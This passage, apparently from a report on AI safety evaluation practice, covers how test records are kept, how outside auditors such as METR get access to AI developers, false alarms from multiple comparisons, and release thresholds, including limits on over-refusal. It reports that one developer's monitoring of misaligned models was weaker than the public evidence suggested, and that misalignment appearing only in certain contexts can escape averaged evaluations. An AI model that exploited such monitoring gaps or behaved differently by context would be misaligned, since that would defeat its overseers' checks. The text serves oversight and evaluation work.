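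The size of an archive is a poor guide to its value for safety work. About 1.1 million of the 8.4 million items in the Stanford archive come from a single dataset, which contains one model's answers, not marked for correctness. AIMS lists both HELM datasets as saturated and their licences as unknown, which could discourage researchers from reusing them. The Anthropic Red Team prompts come from attacks on older models. A new model that refuses them all might still fail against an attacker who adapts to its replies.

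Each record also has to describe how the test was run. HELM ran SimpleSafetyTests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), while the benchmark's creators tested each model under two system prompt conditions. Someone who compared the two sets of results by item name alone could mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference between models. OpenEval therefore stores the original item, the exact input the model received and the model's settings. For the summaries in the table above, a record also needs the run number, the grader's name and version, and any human mark.

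### Access for auditors

Auditors can examine material that is too sensitive to publish. METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR disclosed that, apart from exceptions that it marked, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

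In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but didn't use it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that readers of the public report had no way to reach.

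Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It lists as a limitation that the second kind may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. An average over all contexts would understate such a problem, so an auditor needs to see the individual cases.

Preparing data for an outsider can expose incidents that an evaluator missed. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents overlooked a set of transcripts from models that had internet access. The company noticed them in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and one of them contained the fourth incident.

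METR's access has since widened. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that Anthropic had given six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. But more access doesn't always mean more public evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that it had made redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

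Readers then have to trust the auditor's judgment, which is better than trusting the developer's alone. An auditor can make itself easier to trust by publishing a few simple checks. For example, an auditor who regrades 300 randomly chosen responses and finds no wrong marks can report that the grader's error rate is probably below 1%, without revealing anything about the prompts.

### False alarms and release decisions

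More detailed results also give people more chances to find differences that aren't real. Suppose an archive holds repeated runs of 1,000 items on two versions of a model, and no item's failure probability has changed. Readers who test every item at the usual 5% level will find about 50 "changes". Corrections for multiple comparisons, like the one Xu and Wu used, remove most of them. Fresh runs are a more convincing check. If an evaluator reruns those 50 items on both versions, only two or three will show a change on the same test again.

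A developer can misuse the extra detail too, by highlighting whichever of a dozen measures improved. The best protection is to name the main measures before the test and publish them whatever the result. Evaluators can then use the other measures to decide what to investigate next, but not as evidence of success.

The last objection is that a release decision needs one clear rule. Separate limits on each kind of failure can provide one, but only if the developer states them in advance, which doesn't always happen. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have crossed it. For example, a rule could require that no more than 5% of harmful prompts succeed within ten attempts and that the model refuse no more than 20% of harmless ones. The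 model in the sample report just meets the limit on over-refusals, but attackers succeed within ten attempts on 40% of the harmful prompts, eight times the limit. It would still have passed a rule that required only an average pass rate of 80%.
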